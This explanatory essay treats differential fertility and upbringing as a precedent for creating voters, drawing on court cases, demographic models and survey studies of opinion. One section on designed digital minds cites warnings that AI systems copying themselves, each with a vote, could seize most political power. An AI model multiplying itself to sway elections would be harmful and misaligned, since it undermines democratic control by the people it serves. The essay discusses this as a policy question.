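# Birth and differential fertility as a precedent for creating voters

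## How a birth becomes a vote

In a democracy that gives every adult citizen one vote, a group can enlarge its share of eligible voters by having more children than other groups and raising them in its own ways. Demographers call a lasting difference between groups in their average number of children *differential fertility*. It can occur between churches, ethnic groups, regions and the supporters of rival parties, and over a few generations it can change who wins elections. Democracies generally allow this and do not discount a citizen's vote because her parents had many children.

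Birth is also the only way private people now create new voters. Philosophers and lawyers have begun to ask what would happen to elections if companies, states or individuals could manufacture software minds, each with some claim to a vote. Anyone defending this can cite parents as a precedent, so those who want to restrict it have to explain how having children is different.

People do object to some other ways of adding voters. In 2014 two property developers, Shalom Lamm and Kenneth Nakdimen, wanted to replace a planning board that kept rejecting their proposals in Bloomingburg, a village in New York State. They ran a slate of candidates in the village election and, according to the government's account as reported by Westfair Online, paid a recruiter $30,000 a month to find voters. Twenty-four people had voted in the previous election. This time there were 265 votes, but challenges voided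 more than half of them, and none of the developers' candidates won. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the conspirators offered payments and subsidies to get non-residents to register, backdated leases, and put toothbrushes in empty apartments to make them look occupied. Both men pleaded guilty to conspiracy to corrupt the electoral process. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reported in *Real Estate Developers Sentenced In White Plains Federal Court* that Lamm was sentenced to ten months in prison and Nakdimen to six.

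Much of the wrong in Bloomingburg lay in false claims about where people lived. But if the developers had paid a hundred people to make real homes in the village, on the understanding that they would vote for the slate, many people would still call that an abuse. Hardly anyone would say the same of a couple in the village who raise six children, all of whom grow up to vote as their parents do, and most would find a law against it monstrous. Yet the couple has also spent a lot of money adding voters to a small place, with a fair idea of how they will vote.

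Payment explains only part of the difference. A bribe gives a voter a reason to ignore her own judgement, but a parent who has shaped a child's judgement from infancy doesn't need to offer one.

### The steps from birth to ballot

The first step toward a vote is citizenship, which nearly every child born in the United States acquires at birth. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), a briefing on the Supreme Court case of that name, describes a January 2025 executive order that would have narrowed this rule. The order would have denied citizenship to children whose mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. On June 30, 2026, five justices held that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment. A sixth, Brett Kavanaugh, found only that it violated a statute, which in his view Congress could change.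 Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would have tied citizenship to the parents' permanent home. Samuel Alito would have required that the child owe allegiance to no other country, and he objected that the majority's rule rewards people for entering or staying illegally.

Chief Justice John Roberts made the connection to voting explicit when he described citizenship as the right "to freely participate in our political community", in a line the ABA Journal quoted. The justices disagreed about whose children become citizens, but nobody in the case proposed limiting how many children a citizen may have. Even on the dissenters' readings, the sixth child of two American citizens living in Ohio is as much a citizen as the first. The same holds in countries where citizenship passes by descent. As in Bloomingburg, the suspicion is of adults who cross a boundary rather than of large families.

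Next, the federal government counts the child in the census, which it takes every ten years and which includes infants. States use the totals to draw electoral districts, so the child has political consequences before it is old enough to vote.

A child reaches voting age at eighteen in the United States and most other democracies. Until then, nobody votes on the child's behalf, though some reformers would let parents do so.

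Every American state except North Dakota then requires the new adult to register to vote. Officials ask for her age, citizenship and address, but not who her parents were, how many siblings she has, or whether anyone brought her up to support a party. She registers where she lives now, which may be far from where she grew up. She may also not register or vote at all. Young adults vote at lower rates than older people, so for some years a birth yields, on average, rather less than one vote per election. Children who die or emigrate lower that average further.

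Finally, she votes in secret. Her parents may have hoped for eighteen years that she would vote a particular way, but they cannot check whether she did. Secrecy weakens any hold they have over her. But the paid newcomer also votes in secret, so secrecy does not explain why people treat parents and vote-buyers so differently.

### A head to count and a vote to cast

A birth affects elections in two ways. It adds to the population, which is usually the basis for apportionment, the division of legislative seats among territories. The child will also eventually vote.

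Suppose two districts each have 100,000 residents and one seat. The first has 75,000 eligible voters, while the second, where families are larger, has 50,000. Each vote in the second district therefore has 1.5 times as much weight in choosing a legislator. The children there can't vote, but they increase the weight of their neighbours' votes because they count as residents.

When apportionment counts children, they add weight to the votes of everyone in their constituency, whether or not those voters are parents. If a large family lives among people who detest its politics, the extra weight goes mostly to those people. A group therefore gains from apportionment only to the extent that it lives together and dominates the places where it lives. No group can gain this way where the whole country forms a single constituency, as it does for the lower house in the Netherlands. But once children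 grow up and can vote themselves, their votes move with them and count under any electoral system.

The timing also differs, because a birth counts toward apportionment from the next census, with no minimum age, while the child cannot vote for about eighteen years. A child born in Texas in March 2020 was counted in that April's census and in the population used to draw the districts for November 2022, when the child was two. A child born a few weeks later will not be counted until the 2030 census or affect districts until 2032, and neither child can vote before 2038.

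The U.S. Supreme Court's *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016) is the leading American case on whether children should count when districts are drawn, even though they cannot vote. Texas had drawn its state senate districts to hold roughly equal numbers of people. Differences in district size are usually measured by the maximum deviation, which is the percentage by which the largest district exceeds the ideal size plus the percentage by which the smallest falls short of it. Courts presume that a map is lawful if this figure is under 10 percent. The Texas map's maximum deviation was 8.04 percent by total population, but above 40 percent by eligible or registered voters.

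Sue Evenwel and Edward Pfenninger lived in districts with unusually many eligible voters, so their votes carried less weight than most. They argued that the constitutional rule of "one person, one vote" protects voters, and that Texas must equalise the number of eligible voters in each district, measured by the citizen population of voting age. That measure leaves out adult non-citizens as well as children. The legal question was the same for both groups, but the gap between 8 and 40 percent does not show how much children alone contribute.

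All eight sitting justices rejected the claim. Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion held that a state *may* draw its districts by total population, as every state did. She relied partly on the debates after the Civil War, when Congress considered but rejected allocating House seats by each state's number of legal voters. Representative James G. Blaine had argued that "population is the true basis of representation" because women, children and other nonvoters might have as vital an interest in legislation as voters. Ginsburg added that children have a stake in public schools, and that a legislator serves all the residents of a district, including nonvoters.

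Alito agreed with the result but thought this history far too flattering. The original Constitution counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a free one when it allotted House seats. The slave states insisted on that clause to gain power, he wrote, not because they believed slaveholders represented the people they enslaved. Emancipation made the problem worse, because former slaves would now count in full even where they could not vote. Thaddeus Stevens, who proposed allotting seats by the number of legal voters instead, calculated that the South would gain thirteen House votes.

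His history exposes a weakness in Ginsburg's argument, because a headcount alone does not show whether the people counted benefit. Counting people who cannot vote does them some good if the voters around them share their interests. Parents mostly share their children's interests, at least on schools and playgrounds. Slaveholders, however, gained extra seats because enslaved people were counted, and used those seats against the enslaved.

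In *Evenwel*, the U.S. Supreme Court majority left open whether states may equalise districts by eligible voters, although Texas had asked it to rule that they may. Thomas would have agreed with Texas, while Alito would have waited until a state tried it. A state that tried it and won would remove the effect of births on apportionment in its own legislature. It could not change how House seats are divided among the states, because the Fourteenth Amendment bases that division on "the whole number of persons". India went further in the 1970s and froze its states' shares of parliamentary seats so that those with falling birth rates would not lose representation. None of these measures affects the vote a child casts as an adult, and nobody in *Evenwel* suggested that any should.

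### What passes from parent to child

Differential fertility can change an election result through the children's own votes only if parents pass on something that affects how their children vote. If the children split between the parties exactly as everyone else does, the balance stays the same. *Transmission* is the passing of a belief, affiliation or value from parent to child, whether by upbringing or by genes. *Retention* is the share of children born into a group who still belong to it as adults. If three of a couple's six children leave the church they grew up in, the church gains three adult members from that family, and the other three children may vote against it.

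Religious retention can occur without political transmission, and vice versa. A daughter may remain in her parents' church all her life but vote for the party they loathe, while a son may drop the religion and keep the politics. Evidence that a religious group is growing therefore does not, by itself, show how people will vote.

### Voters that someone designs

A *digital mind* is a mind running on computer hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss machines that have conscious experiences and desires and can reason and decide for themselves. The *designer* of such a mind is the person, company or state that chooses how to build and train it. A *copy* is a digital mind that is duplicated from another and starts with the same values. Because software can be reproduced exactly, quickly and easily, Shulman and Bostrom expect that, given enough hardware,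 a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations do in centuries.

Whether any digital mind could have a claim to a vote is in dispute. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use the political philosopher John Rawls's definition of a person as a being with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system could in principle meet this definition, even without feelings, but that no current system does and none is likely to without deliberate design. They also don't think that artificial persons should simply receive the same rights as human persons, because they would exist and persist so differently. *One person, one vote* requires that officials can count persons, and it is unclear whether a mind and its thousand copies are a thousand and one persons or something else.

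*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined AI whose mind works much like an ordinary adult's. Emma lives under laws and economic arrangements she has no say in, and the paper finds it plausible that this wrongs her. Suppose that it does, and that digital minds like Emma have a claim to vote.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. In his *Keynote Address* (2018), the law professor Ryan Calo imagined an AI that has read the American constitution and asks for the rights to procreate, which it does by making versions of itself, and to vote. He thought that a democracy could grant either right but not both. Bostrom and Shulman reach a similar conclusion in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), arguing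 that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one vote each or regulate the production of such minds.

Humans already hold both of Calo's rights, and being made of flesh can't be the only reason this is accepted. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could make exact duplicates of themselves, they too would face new constitutional rules, perhaps one that made the original share a single vote with the copies. So either something about ordinary births keeps the combination of rights tolerable, or people put up with its electoral effects for the sake of something else, such as the freedom to have a family.

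Three features of ordinary births are the main candidates for what justifies leaving them alone. First, a new voter takes about eighteen years to arrive. Second, parents cannot reliably predict, let alone fix, the values their children will hold as adults. Third, children have an *open upbringing*, meaning that schools, peers, media and law expose them to influences their parents do not control. Each feature might be what justifies leaving births alone or might just happen to be true of them, and a designer might or might not be able to reproduce it.

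## The arithmetic of group size, family size and retention

How much a group gains from larger families depends on its present size, on how many more children it has than everyone else, and on how many of those children stay. A simple model combines the three. Group A makes up a share p of the population. Its women have f_A children on average, and all other women have f_B. A's retention is r, and for now nobody joins from outside. A's share of the next generation is then

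p′ = p·f_A·r / (p·f_A + (1 − p)·f_B)

The denominator is the average number of children per woman in the whole population, and the numerator counts only the children who grew up in A and stayed.

Suppose group A is 20 percent of the population and averages three children per woman, while the rest average 1.6. Out of every 100 women, the 20 in A have 60 children and the other 80 have 128, for a total of 188. If all of A's children stay in the group, its share rises to 31.9 percent in one generation. If 85 percent stay, A keeps 51 of the 188 and its share is 27.1 percent. If 60 percent stay, A keeps 36 and its share falls to 19.1 percent, even though its women have nearly twice as many children as other women.

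Only the ratio between the two family sizes matters here. If both fell by a fifth, every share above would stay the same. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) report in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that, in the United States, religious women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children than those born in the 1940s, and that the drop was about as large among nonreligious women. So a general fall in birth rates need not shrink the advantage of the group with more children.

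### Break-even retention

To find the retention at which A exactly holds its share, set p′ equal to p. The p on each side cancels, which leaves

r* = (p·f_A + (1 − p)·f_B) / f_A

The retention rate A needs to maintain its share of the population is the population's average fertility divided by A's own. In the example it is 1.88 / 3, or about 63 percent, so A can lose more than a third of its children without its share falling.

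A large group with a small fertility advantage can lose a much smaller proportion of its children before its share of the population falls. Pew Research Center estimates that Christians made up 64 percent of Americans in 2020. Its projections in *Modeling the Future of Religion in America* (2022) use fertility rates of 1.9 for Christian women and 1.6 for women with no religion. If everyone who isn't Christian had the lower rate, Christians would need to retain about 94 percent of their children to hold their share without converts. Among Americans in their thirties who grew up Christian, 61 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women still called themselves Christian.

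Break-even retention also rises as A grows, because A's large families pull up the average they have to beat. With fixed rates, A therefore stops growing at a share of

p* = (r·f_A − f_B) / (f_A − f_B)

With 85 percent retention, A makes up just under half the population after four generations and eventually levels off at about 68 percent. With 60 percent retention, it shrinks to about 14 percent and stays there. If retention is below f_B / f_A, which is 53 percent here, A eventually disappears.

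A ends up as the whole population only with full retention. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review, describes a model of this case, in which children reliably take their preferences about family size from their parents. In that model, preferences for large families inevitably win out, and small families can last only if new ways of life that favour them keep appearing.

Arenberg and colleagues object that the children of large families often don't want large families themselves, so a population that contains such a group may still shrink. A group grows in numbers only if the children it keeps more than replace their parents, but it can grow as a share of the population just by shrinking more slowly than everyone else. With 65 percent retention, for instance, A would keep 1.95 children per woman, which is too few to replace two parents but more than the average of 1.88. A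 would then have fewer members but a larger share of the vote.

### People who join

Let s be the fraction of outsiders' children who join A. The formula becomes

p′ = (p·f_A·r + (1 − p)·f_B·s) / (p·f_A + (1 − p)·f_B)

A small group has many outsiders to draw on, so even a low rate of joining helps it a lot. If A retains 60 percent of its own children and 5 percent of outsiders' children join, its share rises to 22.6 percent instead of falling to 19.1. Break-even retention drops from 63 percent to 52. At 60 percent retention, the decline would stop if even one in 80 outsiders' children joined.

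Leaving and joining may also have a common cause. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier built a model in which parents try to pass on a trait, and a child whose parents fail takes on the trait of someone in the wider society. Suppose parents in both groups succeed half the time, and the remaining children copy an adult at random. A then retains 60 percent of its children: the half whose parents succeed, plus the fifth of the other half who copy a member of A. Ten percent of outsiders' children also copy a member of A, so A's share rises to 26 percent, even though the same retention rate made it shrink when nobody could join.

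Outside influence that draws evenly on the whole population therefore weakens the advantage of large families but does not reverse it. In this example, it halves A's gain from about twelve percentage points to six. Outside influence would cancel the gain only if it worked against A more strongly than for it.

Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, use a version of the Bisin–Verdier model in which parents also choose how many children to have and how much effort to put into passing on their traits. Using figures for the United States and the world, they find that groups with high fertility and high retention keep increasing their share of the population and eventually make the total grow. Arenberg and colleagues suspect that retention is too low for that, at least where the trait is the wish for a large family. The two papers are closer on shares than on total numbers, since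 a group can gain share whether or not the total population grows.

All these models simplify parenthood. The model in Arenberg and colleagues has a single sex, so a daughter's type depends only on her mother's. Real parents may belong to different groups, and Pew Research Center found that children are less likely to share their mother's religion when their father doesn't. The formulas also assume that generations are equally long in every group. If mothers in A give birth at 25 on average and other mothers at 30, A has six generations in 150 years while the others have five, and it grows faster than it would from family size alone.

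### Why the electorate lags behind the births

A generation of children enters the electorate gradually. Pew Research Center reported that 7 million eligible voters in the United States were aged 18 or 19 in 2016, or 3 percent of the electorate. One year's births therefore supplied about 1.5 percent of it. Pew also counted 15 million people who reached voting age in the four years to 2018, while the number of eligible voters among the baby boomers and older generations fell by 10 million, mainly because of deaths.

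A hypothetical electorate shows how this slows a group down. It has sixty birth years of equal size, from age 18 to 77, and A makes up 20 percent of each. Then A's families grow to three children while everyone else's stay at 1.6, and A retains 85 percent of its children. From then on, 27.1 percent of each year's babies will belong to A as adults.

For the first eighteen years the electorate doesn't change. After that, a new birth year enters annually and the oldest one leaves, which raises A's share by about 0.12 percentage points a year. A has 21.2 percent of the electorate in year 28 and 23.6 percent in year 48, when its share has risen by about half of the gain that the share formula gives for one generation. Around then the first grandchildren start to vote, and if family sizes have held, A's share among them is higher still, at about 35 percent.

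The lag also applies when family size falls. If A's families shrank to the average in year 20, the larger cohorts born over the previous two decades would still be reaching voting age.

### Cohort-component projection

Real populations don't have birth years of equal size, and two groups seldom have the same mix of ages. Demographers handle this with cohort-component projection, which follows each age group forward separately. The English economist Edwin Cannan proposed the basic method in 1895, and the United Nations and the U.S. Census Bureau both use it. A version that can track several groups at once, and people who move between them, became practical in the 1970s with mainframe computers. Pew Research Center used this version to project American religion from 2020 to 2070. It works in steps of five years:

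1. Count the population by age, sex and group. Pew used five-year age bands, such as women aged 25 to 29, and divided each into Christians, people with no religion and people of other religions.
2. Move everyone up one age band and subtract the people who die on the way. Pew applied the same death rates to all religions.
3. Add immigrants and subtract emigrants, again by age, sex and group.
4. Work out the births. For each band of women between 15 and 49, multiply the number of women in each group by that group's fertility rate at that age. The surviving babies become the new band aged 0 to 4.
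5. Assign the babies to groups. Pew had previously given every child its mother's religion. This time it used a survey of teenagers to estimate how many actually share it.
6. Move people who switch groups. Pew spread most switching evenly over the ages from 15 to 29, so that a woman who leaves Christianity is equally likely to do so in each of the three bands.

The population that comes out of the last step goes back into the first, and ten rounds lead from 2020 to 2070.

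The share formula misses a lot by ignoring age. The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) reported that if all switching stopped, Christians would still fall from 64 percent to 54 percent by 2070, despite having more children than people with no religion. One reason is that Christians are older on average, so more of them die in each round and fewer are of an age to have children. If switching kept rising without limit, Christians would fall to 35 percent. Both scenarios use the same fertility rates, and the 19-point gap comes from different assumptions about switching.

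Those assumptions are the weakest part of such projections. Births and deaths change fairly slowly, and most of the people who will vote in twenty years are already alive, but nobody can count how many people will change their minds. Most of Pew's scenarios assumed that Americans born since 1990 would stop leaving Christianity at about 30. After Pew finished its analysis, new Australian census figures cast doubt on this. In 2016, 170,425 Australians aged 50 called themselves Christian, and five years later 157,097 people aged 55 did. Deaths and migration might explain part of the drop, but the number in this cohort with no religion rose from 79,468 to 100,919 over the same period.

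Kaufmann, Goujon and Skirbekk (2012) used the same method in *American political affiliation, 2003-43* to project the populations of Democratic and Republican supporters over forty years.

### From a group's share to a party's votes

To get from a projection of religious or ethnic groups to an election result, multiply each group's share of the voters by the fraction of the group that supports a given party, and add up the products. Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, write this as

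V = Σ n_g·p_g

where V is the party's share of the vote, n_g is group g's share of the voters, and p_g is the probability that a member of g votes for the party.

Suppose 80 percent of A and 45 percent of everyone else vote for the same party. When A is 20 percent of the voters, the party gets 52 percent of the vote. When A has grown to 27.1 percent, the party gets 54.5 percent. A generation of much larger families has added 2.5 points, and only after its effect has reached the entire electorate. A drop in support among everyone else from 45 percent to about 41.6 would erase that gain, and a drop of that size can happen between one election and the next.

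Calvo and colleagues tested how often such shifts upset demographic forecasts. For American presidential elections from 1952 to 2020, they estimated how people voted by age, sex, race, education, income and type of area, then predicted later elections as if those habits would last. One election ahead, the forecasts' typical error was 22 percent larger than the error from guessing a 50–50 split every time, even though the forecasts used the actual make-up of the later electorate. Demographic change was slow and moved the predictions only a little, while the groups changed their allegiances and the parties changed their platforms.

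This is good evidence against predicting elections from demographic trends, but it doesn't show that the trends have no effect. A steady shift of half a point per election would be very hard to detect among swings of several points, but it could still decide a close contest.

### The Price equation

To find such a push, one has to separate the effect of family size from everything else that changes opinion. The usual tool is an equation that George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist, worked out while studying evolution in London. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from nothing more than the definition of an average. It can be written as

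Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait under study. For membership of A, z is 1 for a parent who belongs to A and 0 for one who doesn't, so the average, z̄, is A's share. On the left, Δz̄ is the change in that share from the parents' generation to the children's. A parent's number of children is w, and its average is w̄. Δz is the average z of a parent's children minus her own z. If a member of A has four children and three stay, her Δz is 0.75 − 1, or −0.25. E means the average over all parents. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive when people with the trait have more children on average than people without it.

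The covariance term measures the effect of family size, which is how much A's share would change if every child matched its parent. The E(w·Δz) term measures drift, the net movement of children away from what their parents were. Drift in larger families counts for more because it involves more children.

For two groups, the covariance is p(1 − p)(f_A − f_B), which in the example is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.4 = 0.224. Dividing this by the average of 1.88 children gives 11.9 percentage points. The drift term depends on retention and joining, as the rounded figures in the table show.

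| Retention in A | Outsiders' children who join | Family size (points) | Drift (points) | A's next share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +11.9 | 0.0 | 31.9% |
| 85% | 0% | +11.9 | −4.8 | 27.1% |
| 62.7% | 0% | +11.9 | −11.9 | 20.0% |
| 60% | 0% | +11.9 | −12.8 | 19.1% |
| 60% | 5% | +11.9 | −9.4 | 22.6% |

At break-even retention, drift exactly cancels family size. Below it, the share falls while the effect of family size is as strong as ever.

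The equation splits up a change whose ingredients are already known. As Gardner stresses, it doesn't predict anything. The next generation may have different family sizes and rates of drift. But the split can correct the natural mistake of assuming that whatever is spreading must have had the advantage in numbers.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, illustrates the mistake with simulated singers. In each of twenty generations, 1,000 learners picked five singers apiece from the previous generation. In one version, singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, so the covariance term favoured complexity. But the learners forgot some of the difficult passages and filled in easier ones. Songs became steadily simpler, and the graph looked almost the same as in another version where simple songs attracted more learners.

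Opinions that are losing support can behave like the complicated songs. American opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58 percent to 25 percent between 2004 and 2018, although opponents of same-sex marriage came from larger families on average and had more children. Vogl and Freese report this in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values* (2020) and ask how common the opposition would have been if family size had nothing to do with it. They call the difference between the actual figure and this hypothetical figure the *composition effect*. They estimate it by weighting each respondent by one over the number of children in the family she grew up in, so that a family with six children counts no more than a family with one.

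A group's share can fall even when the composition effect favours it. With 60 percent retention and no joiners, A falls from 20 percent to 19.1 percent. If all families had been the same size, A would have fallen to 12 percent, so the composition effect is about seven points in A's favour.

This comparison assumes that the children would have held the same views had they grown up in families of a different size. Vogl and Freese point out that parents with fewer children may put more effort into passing on their views to each one. If so, equal family sizes would produce more people with A's views than the reweighting suggests, and the true effect of A's larger families would be smaller than estimated.

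## Measured effects on opinion and party support in the United States and Europe

The clearest measurement of how family size affects public opinion concerns American attitudes to abortion and same-sex marriage. Vogl and Freese used data from the General Social Survey, a long-running series of interviews with samples of American adults. Its interviewers spoke to 19,360 people over 25 between 2004 and 2018, and in most of those years they asked about two-thirds of them for their views on both issues. Vogl and Freese analyzed the 12,017 people who answered at least one of these questions and also said how many siblings they had.

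Opponents of abortion here are people who said no when asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion "for any reason", including those who would allow one after a rape. Opponents of same-sex marriage are people who disagreed that homosexual couples should have the right to marry.

On both questions, opposition was about 25 percentage points higher among people with ten or more siblings than among those with only a few. It also rose with the number of children people had. Childless people over 40, who made up 14 percent of their generation, were the least opposed.

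Across all years, 57 percent of respondents opposed abortion and 41 percent opposed same-sex marriage. Reweighting for family size lowers these figures to 53 percent and 38 percent. Before rounding, the composition effects are 3.6 points for abortion and 3.0 for same-sex marriage, and both are very unlikely to be due to chance. In 2018, an estimated 54.8 million American adults opposed same-sex marriage, 7.9 million more than if family size had had no effect.

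Religion and schooling account for most of the pattern. People who attended services every week had 4.1 siblings on average, compared with 3.4 for those who hardly ever went. High-school dropouts averaged 5.8, and people with postgraduate degrees 2.5. Among people with similar religious lives and education, the link between siblings and opposition to abortion shrank by more than four-fifths, and the link with opposition to same-sex marriage by about 70 to 75 percent. So having many siblings probably does little by itself to make anyone conservative. The composition effect remains, because larger families add more people with these views to the electorate, whatever the source of the views.

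The method removes the effect of only one generation of unequal family size. If conservative families were also larger in the grandparents' time, the 3-point figure leaves out the resulting shift in the parents' opinions. Opponents of same-sex marriage die somewhat younger than its supporters, but Vogl and Freese found the difference too small to offset much of the effect.

### A three-point push against a thirty-three-point fall

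Larger families added about three points to opposition to same-sex marriage over a generation, but opposition still fell by 33 points between 2004 and 2018, an average of 2.4 points a year. At that rate, people changing their minds and younger people replacing older ones offset the three-point increase in about fifteen months.

Opposition fell by about as much among people with many siblings as among people with few, so the gap between them stayed roughly the same. Family size therefore accounted for a growing fraction of the remaining opposition, and by 2018 there were 17 percent more opponents than there would otherwise have been. That percentage grew mainly because total opposition shrank. The composition effect itself rose by only 1.7 percentage points over the period, which could easily be chance.

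Abortion is a better case for the importance of births, because opinion on it barely moved in those years and 3.6 points is a lot on a question that divides the country nearly in half. Even so, the effect is hard to see from one generation to the next. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, which also uses the General Social Survey, separates differences between generations from those between ages and survey years. It finds that the generational differences are small compared with the other two, and casts doubt on the idea that younger generations will make the country more liberal on abortion just by replacing older ones. The data rule out large and moderate differences between generations but not small ones, so an effect of three or four points could go undetected.

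### Why Republicans gained no comparable advantage

Vogl and Freese found that the Republican Party did not benefit from differential fertility, even though it opposes abortion. Each additional sibling made a person 1.5 points less likely to be a Republican.

Race accounts for almost all of the link between number of siblings and party. Black Americans in the sample had two more siblings than white Americans on average, and they overwhelmingly identify as Democrats. When Vogl and Freese looked at white and black respondents separately, the link nearly disappeared. They also found no difference between the number of children Republicans over 40 had and the number other Americans over 40 had, so they did not expect a partisan gap in the next generation.

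The same was true of most other political opinions. The survey asked 63 questions in every wave that could be scored from liberal to conservative, and the ones most strongly linked to family size were about sex, marriage and the family. Opinions on taxes and spending, immigration and guns had weaker links, and some of those were in the opposite direction. Black and white Christians tend to agree about the family but disagree about economic policy and civil rights, so a large religious family may raise children who oppose abortion but vote for either party. Family size can therefore shift the vote in a referendum on abortion while having little effect on a presidential election.

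### A forecast of party support and what happened instead

In a 2012 projection, Kaufmann and colleagues combined survey data on party allegiance with census data and ran several scenarios to 2043. Liberal commentators at the time were predicting that immigration and young voters would give the Democrats a lasting majority, while conservative commentators were hoping that large Republican families would favor their party. Neither group had tested its expectations with demographic projections.

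If trends at the time continued, party support in the United States would change much less than the country's ethnic make-up, because Republicans and Democrats had similar age distributions. The Democrats would gain 2 to 3 per cent more support than the Republicans over forty years, mainly through immigration. Republicans' higher fertility might eventually offset this, but not by 2043. In a draft, Kaufmann and colleagues described the gain as two to three percentage points "from the Republicans", which would move the gap between the parties by twice as much, still a small change over four decades.

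More than half of the forty years have passed, and party support has moved the other way. YouGov analysed 682,534 interviews from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, covering 2007 to 2025. The share of Americans who identified with the Democrats or leaned toward them fell by about seven points, from about half. The Republican share stayed between 35 and 40 percent, while the share with no party at all rose from just over 10 percent to about 20.

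The Democrats lost seven points in under twenty years, more than the two or three points they were predicted to gain in forty. Nearly every major demographic group moved away from them, so changes in the groups' relative sizes can't explain the shift. Such shifts are a problem for any forecast that relies on immigration. Among Hispanic Americans, for example, a growing share claimed no party over the two decades, and more have leaned Republican in the last five years or so.

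The projection would have been a poor guide for planning a campaign, but it may still have been right about the effect of demography alone. Without immigration, the Democrats might have lost nine points instead of seven.

Mormons, who have long had larger families than other Americans, were the most Republican religious group in the mid-2000s. YouGov found that they have since moved substantially toward the Democrats and are now the second most Republican, behind white evangelicals. Large Mormon families therefore add fewer Republican votes than they would if Mormons still voted as they did twenty years ago.

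### Larger families on the right

The results differ when people are grouped by self-described ideology rather than by party. In *Political Attitude and Fertility* (2018), the evolutionary anthropologists Martin Fieder and Susanne Huber asked whether natural selection favours political extremes. In the worldwide data, people at both ends of the spectrum had more children than those in the middle, but in Europe and the United States, people on the right had more children.

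*Demography leads to more conservative European societies* (2024) uses two surveys. In one, 66,188 people in 15 European countries placed themselves on a scale from left to right. In the other, 121,248 people in 12 countries answered questions about family values, including whether homosexual couples should have the same rights as others. In most of the countries, people on the right had more children and grandchildren on average than people on the left.

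The detailed results, quoted at length in the blog post *Fieder & Huber 2024 Suggest a Partial Evolutionary/Genetic Basis for Political Attitudes*, show a weaker pattern. When Fieder and Huber analysed each country separately, controlling for age, sex and education, they found that people on the right had significantly more children in only four countries and significantly more grandchildren in ten. In Israel, which the first survey also included, people on the left had more children and more grandchildren. Results for western Europe were similar in European Social Survey interviews from 2018 to 2020. Among people aged 40 to 79, those on the right had significantly more children in Finland, Iceland, the Netherlands and Spain, but not in the other twelve countries.

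Dolan (2024), in *Demographic differences in fertility linked to generational shifts in the political landscape*, reported that the conservative share in Germany and France grew by 8 to 11 points between the older and younger generations. Almost everyone in the survey was over 50, and it recorded how many children and grandchildren they had, not how those descendants vote. Fieder and Huber inferred the shift from family size, assuming that parents pass on their politics socially and genetically. The figures therefore show how far opinion could move if descendants shared their elders' politics, although children often don't.

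Fieder and Huber's newer study covers the United States and uses the same General Social Survey as Vogl and Freese, but over a much longer period. It includes 22,975 people over 40, sorted into sixteen groups by year of birth, from 1903–07 to 1978–82. *Left-leaning Americans are driving the U.S. birth decline, new study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people on the left and right born early in the century had families of about the same size. The gap opened with those born in 1943–47, who were young adults when the contraceptive pill came into wide use. From that group on, the right stayed at or slightly above 2.1 children, roughly the number that keeps a population level, and the left fell well below it. City Journal's *Shall the Right-Wingers Inherit the Earth?* (2026) puts the left's average in these later groups at around 1.8.

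Suppose a country has equal numbers of people on the left and right, leaving aside the centre, and people on the right have 2.1 children each while those on the left have 1.8. If every child adopted its parents' politics, the right would make up 53.8 percent of the next generation. If a quarter of the children on each side switched, it would make up 51.9 percent. A gain of two to four points would matter in a country with close elections, but it would take a generation to arrive.

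This makes it hard to accept Fieder's suggestion, which Dolan quotes, that demography is behind "much of the 'rightward shift'" in many countries. Right-wing parties have gained more than that between one election and the next, and in the United States the recent shift happened within nearly every group at once.

Two teams using the same survey also disagree about whether politics is related to family size. Part of the explanation is that party and ideology are different. The ideological gap is mostly among white Americans, and Fieder and Huber found no similar gap among black Americans, many of whom vote Democratic without calling themselves liberal. Timing may matter too. Vogl and Freese counted siblings, so they measured the families of their respondents' parents, many of whom were born before the gap appeared. But they also counted respondents' own children and found no Republican advantage,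 which neither explanation fully accounts for.

The American study also does not establish that conservative opinions lead people to have children. Respondents reported their opinions and whether they had children in the same interview, and some may have become more conservative after becoming parents. City Journal notes that research following people over time has found a little of this effect, but has also found that ideology predicts family size long in advance. If parenthood makes people more conservative, it may change an election even if no children inherit their parents' politics.

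### Would the religious inherit the earth?

Two years before he led the 2012 projection, the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* that religious people have more children than secular people, that the strictest groups have the most, and that those groups keep enough of their children in the faith to grow. He concluded that secular societies would become more religious again over time.

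Kaufmann did not deny that religion was declining. In *It still looks like the religious will inherit the earth*, a later reply to critics in MercatorNet, he compares secularism to a runner on a sloping treadmill. It can gain ground only while people leave religion fast enough to outweigh the larger families of the religious. Americans who attend services regularly have about half a child more than those who never do. Kaufmann thinks religious switching and migration matter most in the short run and fertility in the long run, and he expects American secularisation to level off by about 2050.

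The argument depends on people leaving religion more slowly in future. As long as leaving a church has bad social consequences, many half-hearted members stay. Once those consequences ease, they go, and the believers who remain are less likely to leave. Kaufmann thinks this has already happened in France and Scandinavia, where the share of people without a religion has levelled off at around half the population.

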